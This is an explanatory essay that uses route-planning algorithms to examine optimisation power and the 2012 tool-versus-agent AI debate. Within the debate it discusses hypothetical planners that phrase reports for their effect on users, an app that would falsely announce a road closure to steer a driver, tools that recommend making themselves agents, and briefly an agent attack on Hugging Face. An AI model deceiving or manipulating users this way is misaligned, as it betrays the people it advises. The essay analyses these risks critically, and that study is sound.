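The algorithm finds a way to F at the third step, through the town centre, but it can't stop there, because F is listed at 14 minutes and C at only 6, so a route through C could still be faster. The road from C then lowers F's time to 12 minutes. When F comes off the list, its time is final. Any faster route would have to pass through a junction still on the list, but those all take at least as long to reach from A as F does, and no road takes less than zero minutes. The same argument applies to every junction, so the algorithm never has to examine one twice.

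It does waste effort on D and E, because nothing in the procedure indicates which way F lies. A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, adds this information with a *heuristic*, a cheap estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. A* takes junctions off the list in order of

f = g + h

where g is the fastest time found so far from the start and h is the heuristic's estimate of the time still to go. At 60 km/h a car covers one kilometre a minute, so the straight-line distance to F in kilometres is the least number of minutes the rest of the trip could take. This is 8 from A, 4 from B, 5 from C, 12 from D and 13 from E.

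| Junction examined | f | New or improved values of f |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 8 = 8 | B 5 + 4 = 9, C 6 + 5 = 11, D 4 + 12 = 16 |
| B | 9 | F 14 + 0 = 14 |
| C | 11 | F 12 + 0 = 12 |
| F | 12 | stop |

A* finds the same 12-minute route after examining four junctions instead of six. It never examines D, because no route through D could take less than 16 minutes.

### What A* guarantees, and what weighted A* gives up

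A* always finds the fastest route if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining time. Until A* has reached F by the fastest route, some junction on that route is on the list with its correct time. That junction's f can't exceed the total time of the fastest route, so a slower route to F can't come off the list first. In the example, C came off the list before the 14-minute route to F because C's f was 11.

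With some heuristics, A* may examine a junction, later find a faster way to it, and have to examine it again. The survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) gives a condition that prevents this. As the car drives along a segment, the heuristic's estimate of the remaining travel time must never fall by more than that segment's travel time. The time needed to cover the straight-line distance at the top speed meets this condition. If every estimate is zero, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, and if every estimate is exactly right, it examines only junctions on fastest routes.

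Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, multiplies the estimate by a number W greater than 1:

f = g + W × h

This favours junctions that seem close to the goal. On the six-junction map with W = 2, f is 5 + 8 = 13 for B, 6 + 10 = 16 for C and 28 for D. The algorithm examines B, adds F to the list at 14, and takes F off before C. It examines only three junctions, but its route takes 14 minutes instead of 12.

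The route can't be arbitrarily bad, because its cost is at most W times the lowest possible. The proof uses the junction on the fastest route that was still waiting on the list, which here is C:

cost found ≤ g(C) + W × h(C) ≤ W × (g(C) + h(C)) ≤ W × fastest time

In the example, these four quantities are 14, 16, 22 and 24. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) uses the same chain of inequalities to prove the bound for a version that searches from both ends. The driver's route is 17% worse than the best one, while the bound allows up to 100%. Such a gap seems to be common, since _Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality_ (2019) tested 568 problems with six heuristics and found that W is often a very loose bound.

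Another method, focal search, keeps the guarantee but gives the programmer more freedom. As *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) explains, focal search finds the lowest f on the list and can then pick any junction whose f is at most W times that value. The programmer can use any other rule to choose among these junctions, even one that sometimes overestimates.

Straight-line distance works well on this small map, but on real roads it saves little or no search time when the aim is the fastest route. Most roads are much slower than the fastest motorway, so distance divided by the top speed is a poor estimate of travel time. Bast and colleagues note that assuming a lower top speed can speed up the search, but the answer may then be wrong. On the six-junction map, assuming 30 km/h instead of 60 doubles every estimate, which has the same effect as setting W to 2.

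Landmarks give better estimates without this risk. Before any driver asks for a route, the planner calculates and stores the travel times between a few landmark junctions and everywhere else. Suppose E is a landmark, 21 minutes from F and 9 from A. The trip from A to F must then take at least 21 − 9 = 12 minutes, because otherwise driving from E to F through A would take less than 21. The true time from A to F is 12 minutes, so this estimate is exactly right, while the straight-line estimate was only 8.

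### 220 segments for 184,756 routes

The city of ten blocks by ten is even easier to search, because its one-way streets determine the order for visiting the junctions. The planner starts with a time of zero at the south-west corner and works towards the north-east. At each junction, it adds the fastest time to the western neighbour to the time for the segment from there, does the same for the southern neighbour, and takes the smaller sum. The other 20 junctions on the south and west edges have only one way in, and the remaining 100 have two, so the planner uses each of the 220 segments once and makes 100 comparisons.

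A program that timed every route separately would look up 184,756 × 20 segment times, or about 3.7 million, for the same 17.5 bits.

The sweep needs so little work because each comparison eliminates many routes at once. When one way of reaching a junction is slower than another, the planner can discard every route that begins with it, because no continuation can make up the difference. The junction in the middle of the city has 252 routes leading to it and 252 leading on to the destination, so 63,504 routes pass through it. Once the planner has found the fastest way to the middle, only 252 of these could still be the best.

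| Side of the city | Segments | Routes | Score of the fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks | 220 | 184,756 | 17.5 bits |
| 20 blocks | 840 | 137,846,528,820 | 37.0 bits |
| 40 blocks | 3,280 | about 1.1 × 10²³ | 76.5 bits |

Doubling the side from ten blocks to twenty adds 19.5 bits to the score, but the planner does less than four times as much work. The work per bit rises from 13 segments to 23.

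All this depends on each segment adding its own separate amount to the route's total. Suppose speeds vary with the time of day and the driver also minds paying tolls. One way of reaching a junction is quicker, and another is slower but cheaper. The planner can't discard either, because which is better overall depends on the traffic further on. Bast and colleagues report that adding fixed charges to time-dependent travel times makes the problem NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the map grows. They add that an approximate method makes negligible errors in practice. If only the speeds vary, Dijkstra's algorithm still works, as long as setting off later never gets the driver there earlier.

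### Doing the work in advance

Dijkstra's algorithm takes too long for a busy website if the map covers a continent. In the survey's main test, on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million junctions, it examined 9.3 million of them on average and took 2.2 seconds. But roads change slowly and millions of people use the same ones, so it makes sense to do most of the computation before anyone asks for a route.

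*Contraction hierarchies* do this by ranking the junctions by importance and removing the least important first. If the fastest route between two neighbours of a removed junction runs through it, the program adds a shortcut between them with the same travel time. Suppose the order on the six-junction map is E, D, B, C, A, F. E is a dead end, and D becomes one once E is gone, so removing them needs no shortcuts. Removing B needs none either, because the route from A to F takes 14 minutes through B but 12 through C. Removing C would lose that faster route, so the program adds a 12-minute shortcut from A to F.

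To answer a request, the planner puts all the junctions back, keeps the shortcuts, and searches from both ends. Each search only moves to more important junctions. The search from E reaches D after 5 minutes, A after 9, and F, along the shortcut, after 21. The search from F can't move to a more important junction, so the two searches meet at F and the answer is 21 minutes. This always works because both searches reach the most important junction on the fastest route with the correct time. The planner then unpacks the shortcut to recover the turn at C.

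*Hub labelling* doesn't need to search the map when a request comes in. Each junction has a list of *hubs* with the travel time to each, and the lists for any two junctions share a hub on the fastest route between them. One can build good lists from a contraction hierarchy by recording the junctions that the upward search from each junction reaches. The list for E then contains A at 9 minutes and F at 21, and the list for B contains A at 5 and F at 9. For a trip from E to B, the planner adds the two times for each shared hub, which gives 14 minutes through A and 30 through F, and takes the smaller total.

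Bast and colleagues tested these methods on a single core of what was then an ordinary server processor:

| Method | Preparation | Storage | Junctions examined | Average query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | none | 0.4 GiB | 9,326,696 | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 5 minutes | 0.4 GiB | 280 | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | 37 minutes | 18.8 GiB | none | 0.56 microseconds |
| Table of all pairs (estimated) | 145 hours | 1.2 million GiB | none | 0.06 microseconds |

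Hub labels answer a query almost four million times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. The preparation is also search effort, but the faster queries soon make up for the time it takes. Preparing a contraction hierarchy, for example, takes about as long as 140 searches with Dijkstra's algorithm.

All four methods give the same answer. According to the survey, solution quality was once an important difference between algorithms but no longer is, because all the leading ones provably find the fastest route. A driver who switches from Dijkstra's algorithm to hub labels gets the route two seconds sooner, but the drive takes just as long. In this report's terms, search effort has fallen enormously while optimisation power has stayed the same.

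A method is exact only if its proof and program are correct. A popular older trick, considering only major roads once the search is far from both ends, doesn't guarantee the best route. The survey also mentions that researchers found a flaw in a faster way of preparing another method, which could have caused it to return slower routes.

Speed can still improve routes indirectly, by keeping the map up to date. A traffic jam makes stored shortcuts wrong, and repeating the whole preparation is slow. Some planners therefore split the preparation into a part that depends only on the layout of the roads and a faster part that depends on travel times. By 2015 such methods could incorporate current traffic in under a second. Drivers get better routes because the map is more accurate, while the search still finds the optimum for the map it is given.

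### Faster than Dijkstra, in theory

Computer scientists long believed that nobody could improve much on Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the fastest routes from one junction to all the others. With n junctions and m road segments, its best version takes time proportional to m + n log n. The n log n comes from always examining the closest remaining junction next, which amounts to sorting the junctions by distance. But solving the problem requires only the distances, not their order. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a star-shaped map, where every road leads out from the start. The road lengths give all the distances, but putting them in order takes extra work.

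*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids the full sort. Its running time is proportional to m log^(2/3) n, which grows more slowly than that of Dijkstra's algorithm on maps with few roads per junction. The difficulty is that the *frontier*, the set of junctions through which all the remaining fastest routes must pass, can contain a large share of the map. The new algorithm first extends routes from the whole frontier for k rounds without sorting. This finishes the destinations fewer than k junctions from the frontier. Any frontier junction that is still needed must lead to at least k others, so at most one in k of the junctions being processed can be needed. The algorithm keeps only those, divides the problem into smaller ranges of distance, and repeats the procedure in each.

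Further improvements followed within about a year. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that takes roughly m √(log n log log n) time for such maps. Gholami and Hajiaghayi report an average time of m + n log log log n, which is almost proportional to the size of the map, but only for maps without one-way streets.

The 2025 algorithm does not help drivers yet. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, programmed it and compared it with Dijkstra's algorithm on random graphs, grids and American road networks. Dijkstra's was generally three to four times faster. On the full US network of about 23 million junctions, Dijkstra's took about 4 seconds and the new algorithm took about 19.

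The new algorithm is slower on the US network because it saves only a factor of (log₂ n)^(1/3), or 2.9, while its more complicated steps take about ten times as long. It would become faster than Dijkstra's algorithm when log₂ n exceeds the cube of the slowdown per step. Castro and colleagues estimate that this would take around 10²⁹⁷ junctions for road networks, and their most optimistic figure for any type of map is 10⁶⁷.

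The algorithm in *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) is an even more extreme case. Its faster branch can run only on maps with more than 2^(2⁸²¹¹) junctions, where the exponent 2⁸²¹¹ has 2,472 digits. On any smaller map it uses Dijkstra's algorithm.

These algorithms also leave the answer unchanged. Castro and colleagues checked their program's results against Dijkstra's on every dataset. While writing the program, they found that the 2025 algorithm could process some junctions twice, contrary to a remark in the original paper. Duan and colleagues confirmed the problem and the proposed fix.

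### A puzzle without a good map

Solving a Rubik's Cube is also a route-planning problem, with positions as junctions and turns as segments. But the Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so a table of their distances from the solved state would have over 100,000 times as many entries as the impractical table for Western Europe. The Cube also has no obvious equivalent of straight-line distance. Counting misplaced pieces is misleading, because a single quarter turn displaces eight pieces, while a cube with three misplaced pieces takes several turns to solve.

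Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube as an example in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), an essay mainly about whether advanced AI could be a tool and not an agent. He argued that planners for hard problems must approximate, even if they can score any given plan exactly. He said nobody could compute the shortest solution to every cube, because there is no perfect way to measure the distance between two positions. He also said it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20.

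His dates are about right. The Cube went on sale worldwide in 1980, Michael Reid proved in 1995 that one position needs 20 moves, and Tomas Rokicki and colleagues showed in 2010 that 20 are always enough. But the claim about shortest solutions needs qualifying, because in 1997 Richard Korf published a program that found the shortest solutions to ten randomly scrambled cubes, with a median of 18 moves.

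Korf's program used a relative of A* with a heuristic based on simpler puzzles. The cube's eight corners have only 88,179,840 arrangements, so a computer can store the exact number of moves needed to solve the corners alone from each one. This number is never more than the whole cube needs, because solving the whole cube also solves its corners. Korf made similar tables for two groups of edge pieces and used the largest of the three numbers as the estimate. This estimate averaged only about 9 moves, so the program still had to search for a long time to find a solution of 18 moves.

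Yudkowsky was therefore right that nobody had a perfect measure of distance that was easy to compute. He was also right if he meant that nobody could list the shortest solutions for all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. But a search with an imperfect heuristic can still find the shortest solution for a particular cube, though it takes more computation than it would with a perfect one.

His guess about route planners was less accurate. He wrote that to design Google Maps he would start with A* and, if that was too slow, switch to weighted A*, which does not guarantee the best route. The methods in the 2015 survey are much faster than A* and still guarantee the best route, because they use the fact that long trips converge on a few important roads. His point about approximation applies to problems that lack such structure, or whose structure nobody has found.

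### Learning the objective from drivers

A perfect search procedure still recommends poor routes if the objective is wrong. Drivers care about tolls, road surfaces and simple directions as well as time, and they can't easily say how many minutes each is worth. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the objective from behaviour. Given a map and the routes people took, it looks for rewards under which those routes would have been good choices.

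Suppose most drivers on the six-junction map go from A to F through the town centre, although the bypass is two minutes faster. A learning program could fit these trips by adding a penalty worth more than two minutes somewhere on the bypass. These trips alone don't show whether the drivers dislike the road from A to C or from C to F, or why. Trips between other places can narrow this down. If drivers going from A to C usually take the direct road, the penalty probably belongs on the road from C to F.

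*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes how Google applied this to the whole world's roads. The program must repeatedly work out what drivers with the current rewards would do, considering all the reasonable alternatives for each trip, so it can't divide the world into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area. Google compressed the map and split it by region. It also introduced a method that gives each possible turn a probability near the route the driver took. Beyond an adjustable horizon, the method uses a planner that takes the best route and needs less computation. With an unlimited horizon, it becomes an older method called MaxEnt, which models drivers with the same kind of maximally random policy that MEG uses for the mouse. With the best horizon, the program was 70% faster than MaxEnt and more accurate.

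Google uses the resulting model, which has 360 million parameters, to calculate a reward for every road segment in advance, and stores the results. When somebody asks for directions, an ordinary graph search still finds the route, but it now looks for the one with the highest total learned reward.

A learned objective can also make up for errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google Maps had marked a road as private because of a large gate and was sending drivers on a detour. Local drivers used the road without trouble, since the gate was almost never closed, and the program learned to give that segment a large positive reward. The reward corrected the map's error about whether the road was open, rather than reflecting a special preference for that road.

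Google measured the improvement by the *route match rate*, the percentage of trips in which the driver's route exactly matched the one Google Maps suggested. Compared with the existing system, the rate rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for motorcycles, scooters and other two-wheelers. These gains are relative, and Barnes doesn't give the actual rates. If the rate for driving had been 40%, for example, it would have risen to 46.4%.

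A higher match rate can come with slower routes. If 80 of every 100 drivers go from A to F through the town centre, switching the suggestion from the bypass to the centre raises the match rate from 20% to 80% but makes the suggested route two minutes slower. The switch is an improvement if the drivers have good reasons to avoid the bypass, and a mistake if they just don't know about it. The match rate is the same in both cases. It may also partly reflect Google's own influence, since some drivers presumably took a route because an app suggested it.

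## Whether a route planner has a goal

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He thought the institute assumed that an advanced AI system would be an agent with a utility function. In a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, he argued that Google Maps plans routes far better than he does but doesn't seek to maximise any utility. It scores several routes and displays the best one. If he doesn't like that route, he can change the settings or ignore it.

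### Karnofsky's case for tools

A route planner does contain an objective, so Karnofsky's claim may look wrong. But he was talking about what happens to the result of the search. He imagined two programs that both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some quantity. An *agent* then carries out that action. A *tool* summarises the calculation for a person, with the likely consequences and some other actions that would score well. In a dialogue with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, he wrote out a tool of this kind, which amounts to four steps:

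1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action and score it with that function.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user.

These steps do not instruct the program to bring about a high score in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone to get one. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, but no such function drives the software. One can fit a utility function to any behaviour, a fact Shah used six years later in his example of a twitching robot.

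Karnofsky also argued that almost all software can run this way. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily display its best answers with a score for each. Programmers can leave out the acting wherever they can separate it from the scoring. Some people objected that a planner would need to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work with the data it had and report which further data would help. He concluded that people should expect advanced AI to consist of tools by default, and that tools would be much safer than agents.

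### Yudkowsky's objections

Karnofsky's program scores every possible action. It could do this in the ten-by-ten city, but in a forty-by-forty city, a computer that scored a billion routes a second would need about 3.4 million years. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* points out that Google Maps doesn't check every route. A planner for harder problems has to take shortcuts and settle for a good answer, and the answer it finds depends on the shortcuts as well as the objective. On the six-junction map, for example, A* picks the 12-minute bypass and weighted A* picks the 14-minute route through the town centre. Exact methods exist for road routes, but if somebody asks a planner for a new cancer drug, the shortcuts may determine much of the answer.

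Yudkowsky's other main objection concerns the report in the last step. He lists four components that Karnofsky's program needs but nobody has explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a plan without trying every possible one, and explaining it. Google Maps has a simple version of each. The user types in a destination and ticks a box to avoid tolls, the map supplies the travel times, the search is a solved problem, and a line on the screen explains the result. A planner that handled every kind of problem could not use these simple versions.

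Suppose someone asks a planning program how to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of the two best plans would destroy her music collection. A useful report would mention that loss. But a list of every consequence would never end, so the program needs a model of what the user cares about to choose which ones to report. It may also need a model of how he will understand its words. Yudkowsky suspects that such a program would have to choose its words for their effect on the user, which is the kind of choice Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

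A reader gave an example of how such a choice could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will soon die whatever he does. In despair, he kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the report was accurate. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a discussion from the same year, another reader replied that a tool would normally choose its answer and its presentation separately, so nothing would adjust the presentation to make the answer come true.

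Karnofsky thought that software developers had already dealt with these difficulties. He couldn't follow Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen let him understand its predictions and see why it recommended a route. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He preferred the example of the program that won the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways to find out why it recommended a film, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked. Google's route planner has since become harder to explain too, because a learned model now scores the road segments.

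Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval. People notice the programs that display suggestions because those are the ones they look at.

### The driver who ignores advice

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had answered a different proposal from Karnofsky's. One of them took "tool" to mean a program for a small, well-understood problem, such as planning routes or arranging products on shelves. Its users could test it in simulations before relying on it, and its mistakes would stay small. Others replied that Karnofsky had told Tallinn that the planner he proposed wasn't necessarily narrow. They were right about the proposal, but the first reader had a good point about Google Maps. Its map contains roads and travel times but nothing about how a driver reacts to a suggestion, so the search can't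 exploit her reactions.

Another reader suggested that a more general planner could keep this advantage by predicting each plan's results on the assumption that the user follows it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a similar distinction between two searches an adviser can run. The first looks for the action that would have the best results if the client took it. The second looks for the advice that would have the best results given how the client would respond, and only this search favours manipulation.

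A driver at A on the six-junction map half trusts her app. When it recommends the bypass, she takes it half the time and otherwise drives through the centre, so she averages 13 minutes. If the app falsely announced that the centre was closed, she would always take the bypass and average 12 minutes. A program that ranks messages by her average travel time would send the false message. A program that ranks routes by how long they take if she drives them would just recommend the bypass, because its ranking doesn't depend on how likely she is to follow the advice.

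Drexler adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. For example, if developers tuned an app on live drivers to raise Google's route match rate, the tuning would favour persuasive suggestions as well as good ones.

### The server, the driver and the taxi

Optimisation power, robustness and MEG give different results for three systems that use the same planning software. The first is a *planning server*, which receives a start and a destination and sends back a route. The second is an app together with a driver who follows its route. The third is a self-driving taxi.

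If the outcomes are routes on the map of the ten-by-ten city, the server scores 17.5 bits for returning the fastest. If the outcomes are journeys on real roads, and the car stays parked with or without the server, it scores zero. The route calculation also isn't robust to disturbances. If a fault changes the stored time for C from 6 minutes to 60 just after Dijkstra's algorithm has examined A, the algorithm returns the 14-minute route, because it never examines A again and so doesn't correct the number. MEG, which measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than random choice does, is also zero for a utility function that favours short journeys, because the server alone can't affect journeys.

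Connecting the server to drivers does not by itself give it the goal of getting them to their destinations quickly. If every driver started doing the opposite of what the app recommends, a system that aimed at short journeys would recommend the town centre, so that everyone took the bypass. The server would keep recommending the bypass, so it isn't an agent with respect to arrival times by the test of Kenton and colleagues, who look for systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. This supports Karnofsky's description of Google Maps.

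The server treats each request as new, and the persistence comes from the loop of phone, server and driver. The app compares the phone's position with the planned route, and if the driver strays, it sends the server a new request with the same destination and her current position as the start. Suppose she misses the turn for C and reaches B after 5 minutes. The fastest route from B to F takes 9 minutes, so she arrives after 14. If she had gone west to D instead, she would have turned round and arrived after 20. Rerouting lets her reach F from every junction on the map, whereas a printed list of turns for the route through C would get her there only from A or C.

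In the ten-by-ten city, a driver who follows the app perfectly scores 17.5 bits of optimisation power. If she misses a turn and rerouting leaves her on the 40th fastest route, she scores 12.2. Her MEG for short journeys is one bit for each junction where she had a choice, for a total of between 10 and 19 bits, depending on where the fastest route runs. If she misses one turn in 20, each junction contributes at most 0.71 bits. But because MEG covers only the situations that occur, a driver who makes no mistakes gets the same score with a printed list as with the app, although only the app could have rerouted her after a mistake.

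A self-driving taxi that takes the fastest route also scores 17.5 bits over routes. It would score more if the outcome space included crashes and wrong turns, which a human driver prevents in the second system. The taxi can recover from being on the wrong street, and it won't miss a turn because of a conversation. But a software fault can now affect the steering as well as the directions, with no driver to overrule it. The taxi's MEG at junctions is the same as a perfect driver's, but also recording a choice between braking, coasting and accelerating every second could add up to 1,900 bits over a 20-minute trip.

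| | Planning server | App and driver | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power over routes | 17.5 bits on the map, 0 on the road if nobody drives | 17.5 bits without mistakes | 17.5 bits without mistakes |
| Recovery from disturbances | None if a stored time is wrong | From any junction, while she follows the app | From any junction, unless the software fails |
| MEG for short journeys | 0 | Up to 1 bit per choice of turn | Up to 1 bit per choice of turn, plus any for the pedals |

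### Selection and control

Demski's distinction between selection and control explains most of these differences. The server is a selection process. Its options are all on the map, it can score one without affecting the others, and only the final answer matters. One can measure its optimisation power by comparing that answer with a random route. A car on the road is part of a control process, in which it takes one path and every turn matters. The alternatives never happen, so the score depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

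*Selection vs Control* observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it, as the app and the taxi do. We then have to judge the search by its results on the map and the whole system by its results in the world. If a bridge has closed but is still on the map, the server can score 17.5 bits on the map even though the closure stops the driver.

But a controller doesn't need to run a search. Suppose somebody works out the fastest way to F from every junction and writes it on a card: from A go to C, from B to F, from C to F, from D to A, and from E to D. As long as the travel times don't change, a driver who reads the street signs and follows the card behaves exactly as she would with the rerouting app, so she gets the same scores for optimisation power, robustness and MEG. The card doesn't contain any travel times or an instruction to be quick,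 so she steers reliably towards a goal that isn't written on it. The server does have an explicit objective, but it doesn't steer anything.

Demski doesn't have an exact definition of the distinction between selection and control. He considers defining selection as having perfect feedback about each option, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He prefers to say that selection happens offline, where only the end result counts, and control happens online, where every step counts. A commuter comparing two roads to find the faster one can test either on any morning, as in selection, but each test is a real journey, so Demski would call it control. Natural selection doesn't fit this definition, because it happens online.

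Even a search algorithm such as A* faces a controller's problem, because it must decide which junction to examine next and can't recover time spent on a bad choice. Demski therefore considers the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. That fits the route planner well, since we can treat it as a selector when we study how it compares routes and as part of a controller when we study its effect on traffic.

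### Services that are not agents

Drexler accepts that AI systems could become superhuman at most tasks, but denies that this requires a superhuman agent. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, some of which develop new services. Agents are one kind of service in the collection. A route planner already depends on separate programs for predicting traffic, updating the map and finding the route. Each program may do its job extremely well, but it doesn't follow that together they maximise anything.

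Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can limit what a system does. In hub labelling, for example, the pressure to be fast left the program that serves drivers able to do little except compare two short lists. This doesn't show that planning for open-ended problems can become equally simple, and he lists ways advanced services could cause harm, including by helping people build dangerous agents.

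### Why tools may turn into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep replacing tools with agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, but removing the person lifts that limit. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone, but from around 2007 their losses increasingly came from human mistakes. Speed matters less for route planning, since a driver doesn't slow down the search, but Gwern notes that people really want to arrive without driving rather than to get good directions.

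Gwern also doubts that a popular tool merely gives advice. Thousands of drivers follow Google Maps, and together they change the traffic. He mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. Suppose 4,000 commuters can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The commuters split evenly, so each needs 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. An app then reveals a lane that connects the two narrow roads and takes no time to drive, so drivers can skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so this is the fastest route for every driver. All 4,000 take it, and each now needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The app has added 15 minutes to every commute, although no part of it selects for that effect.

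The other part of Gwern's argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system can learn and compute better if it chooses which data to collect and what to work on. He adds a short proof that since an agent can always refrain from acting, the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show that the advantage is large. Many of his examples are choices inside a computation, and by that standard A* is more of an agent than Dijkstra's algorithm, even though both only return a route. His argument is stronger for choosing which data to collect, because a planner would have to send some drivers down an unused road to learn its travel time. Karnofsky's tool would instead recommend the experiment and leave the decision to a person.

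*Tools want to become agents* (2014) suggests that a capable planner might recommend turning itself into an agent, because the best plan makes good use of the available resources, including the AI system itself. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build a safe, capable tool could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. It also quotes a later post in which Drexler wrote that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

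For some years the evidence was mixed. Karnofsky had thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts worried about the institute's arguments. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he reported that he had changed his view after getting to know the field. In 2023, a reader of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides fairly wrong, because language models had turned out surprisingly general yet "extremely non-agentic".

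That description is now out of date. By 2026 companies were selling language models as agents that write and run programs, use websites and book flights. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and demand from users. Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, so he isn't a neutral source, but the products support this explanation, and it is what we would expect from Gwern's economic argument.

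His claim about intelligence is harder to assess. A critic replied to him that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, with agency added afterwards. Current agents partly fit that description, since developers train a model first on text and then on tasks in which it acts. The same model can often answer questions in a chat window or work as an agent, so Karnofsky was right that the two can be separated. He was too optimistic in expecting conventional wisdom to discourage people from letting a computer act before they were very sure it would be helpful, since companies released agents as an ordinary line of business.

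Drexler expected competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Most uses of agents still fit this expectation, because a person sets the task and the agent chooses the steps, much as a taxi passenger names the destination but doesn't choose the turns. The attack on Hugging Face did not, because another agent set the agents' goal.

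## Whether the concepts explain success or only restate it

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a route planner has a goal, but not about which routes it finds. So "goal" and "optimisation power" may add nothing to a description of what a system achieves. Suppose someone asks why a driver crossed the ten-by-ten city so quickly, and we answer that her app exerts 17.5 bits of optimisation power. We calculated that figure from the rank of her route, so we have only said that she took the fastest route because she took the fastest route. Molière mocked this kind of answer in a play where a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

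The objection applies to goals too. As Shah's example of the twitching robot showed, some utility function fits any behaviour, so anyone can "explain" an action by saying that the system wanted to do it. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the measure was any use. A defender can reply that attributing goals to a system improves predictions, that researchers can identify what inside a system produces its success, or that they can measure a system's abilities separately from its use of them.

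### A coin that always lands heads

In his post, Yudkowsky already replies that the concepts help us predict events. He argues that knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of future events by more than the length of the description of the mind.

Suppose a driver crosses the city every morning, and the travel times change daily. Two observers know the times, and one wants to tell the other which routes she took. Naming one of the 184,756 routes takes 17.5 bits. Describing her goal, together with a program that finds the fastest route, might take 1,000 bits. If she always takes the fastest route, the second observer can work out every trip from that description, which takes fewer bits than naming every route once there are 58 trips. If she takes the fastest route on only 80% of mornings and some other route at random on the rest, the first observer must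 also send about 4.2 bits per trip on average, and the total is smaller only once there are 76 trips.

Yudkowsky's example of a goal that never saves as many bits as it takes to state is a coin that always lands heads. "The coin always wants to come up heads" predicts nothing that "the coin always comes up heads" doesn't, and it is longer. The driver would be like the coin if the travel times never changed. Naming her route once would take 17.5 bits and predict every later trip, so the 1,000 bits would be unnecessary.

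Yudkowsky concludes that describing a system by its goal works better than describing it mechanically when we can't predict its intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The observer has to use some of her evidence to infer what the mind wants and some to infer how powerful it is, so he counts only what she predicts beyond that evidence in favour of the goal description.

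To judge whether an outcome is evidence of an optimiser, an observer needs to know how likely it would be with an optimiser as well as without one. The score in bits covers only the second. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser, because they would be so unlikely without one. A reader objected that this considers only one hypothesis, which is the usual complaint about p-values. Suppose a driver either follows the app, which always finds the fastest route, or picks a route at random. If she takes the 180th fastest, she scores 10 bits, yet her choice proves that she wasn't following the app.

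The concepts have predictive content, because a goal inferred from some trips can turn out wrong on others. But a concept can predict success without identifying its cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Yudkowsky also accepts that his test depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a person's behaviour from the workings of the brain, without needing goals. And two systems can fit the same prediction for different reasons. The driver with the card of turns takes the same route as the driver with the rerouting app only until the travel times change. To predict what they will do then, we need to know how each of them chooses a route.

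### What a competent agent must know

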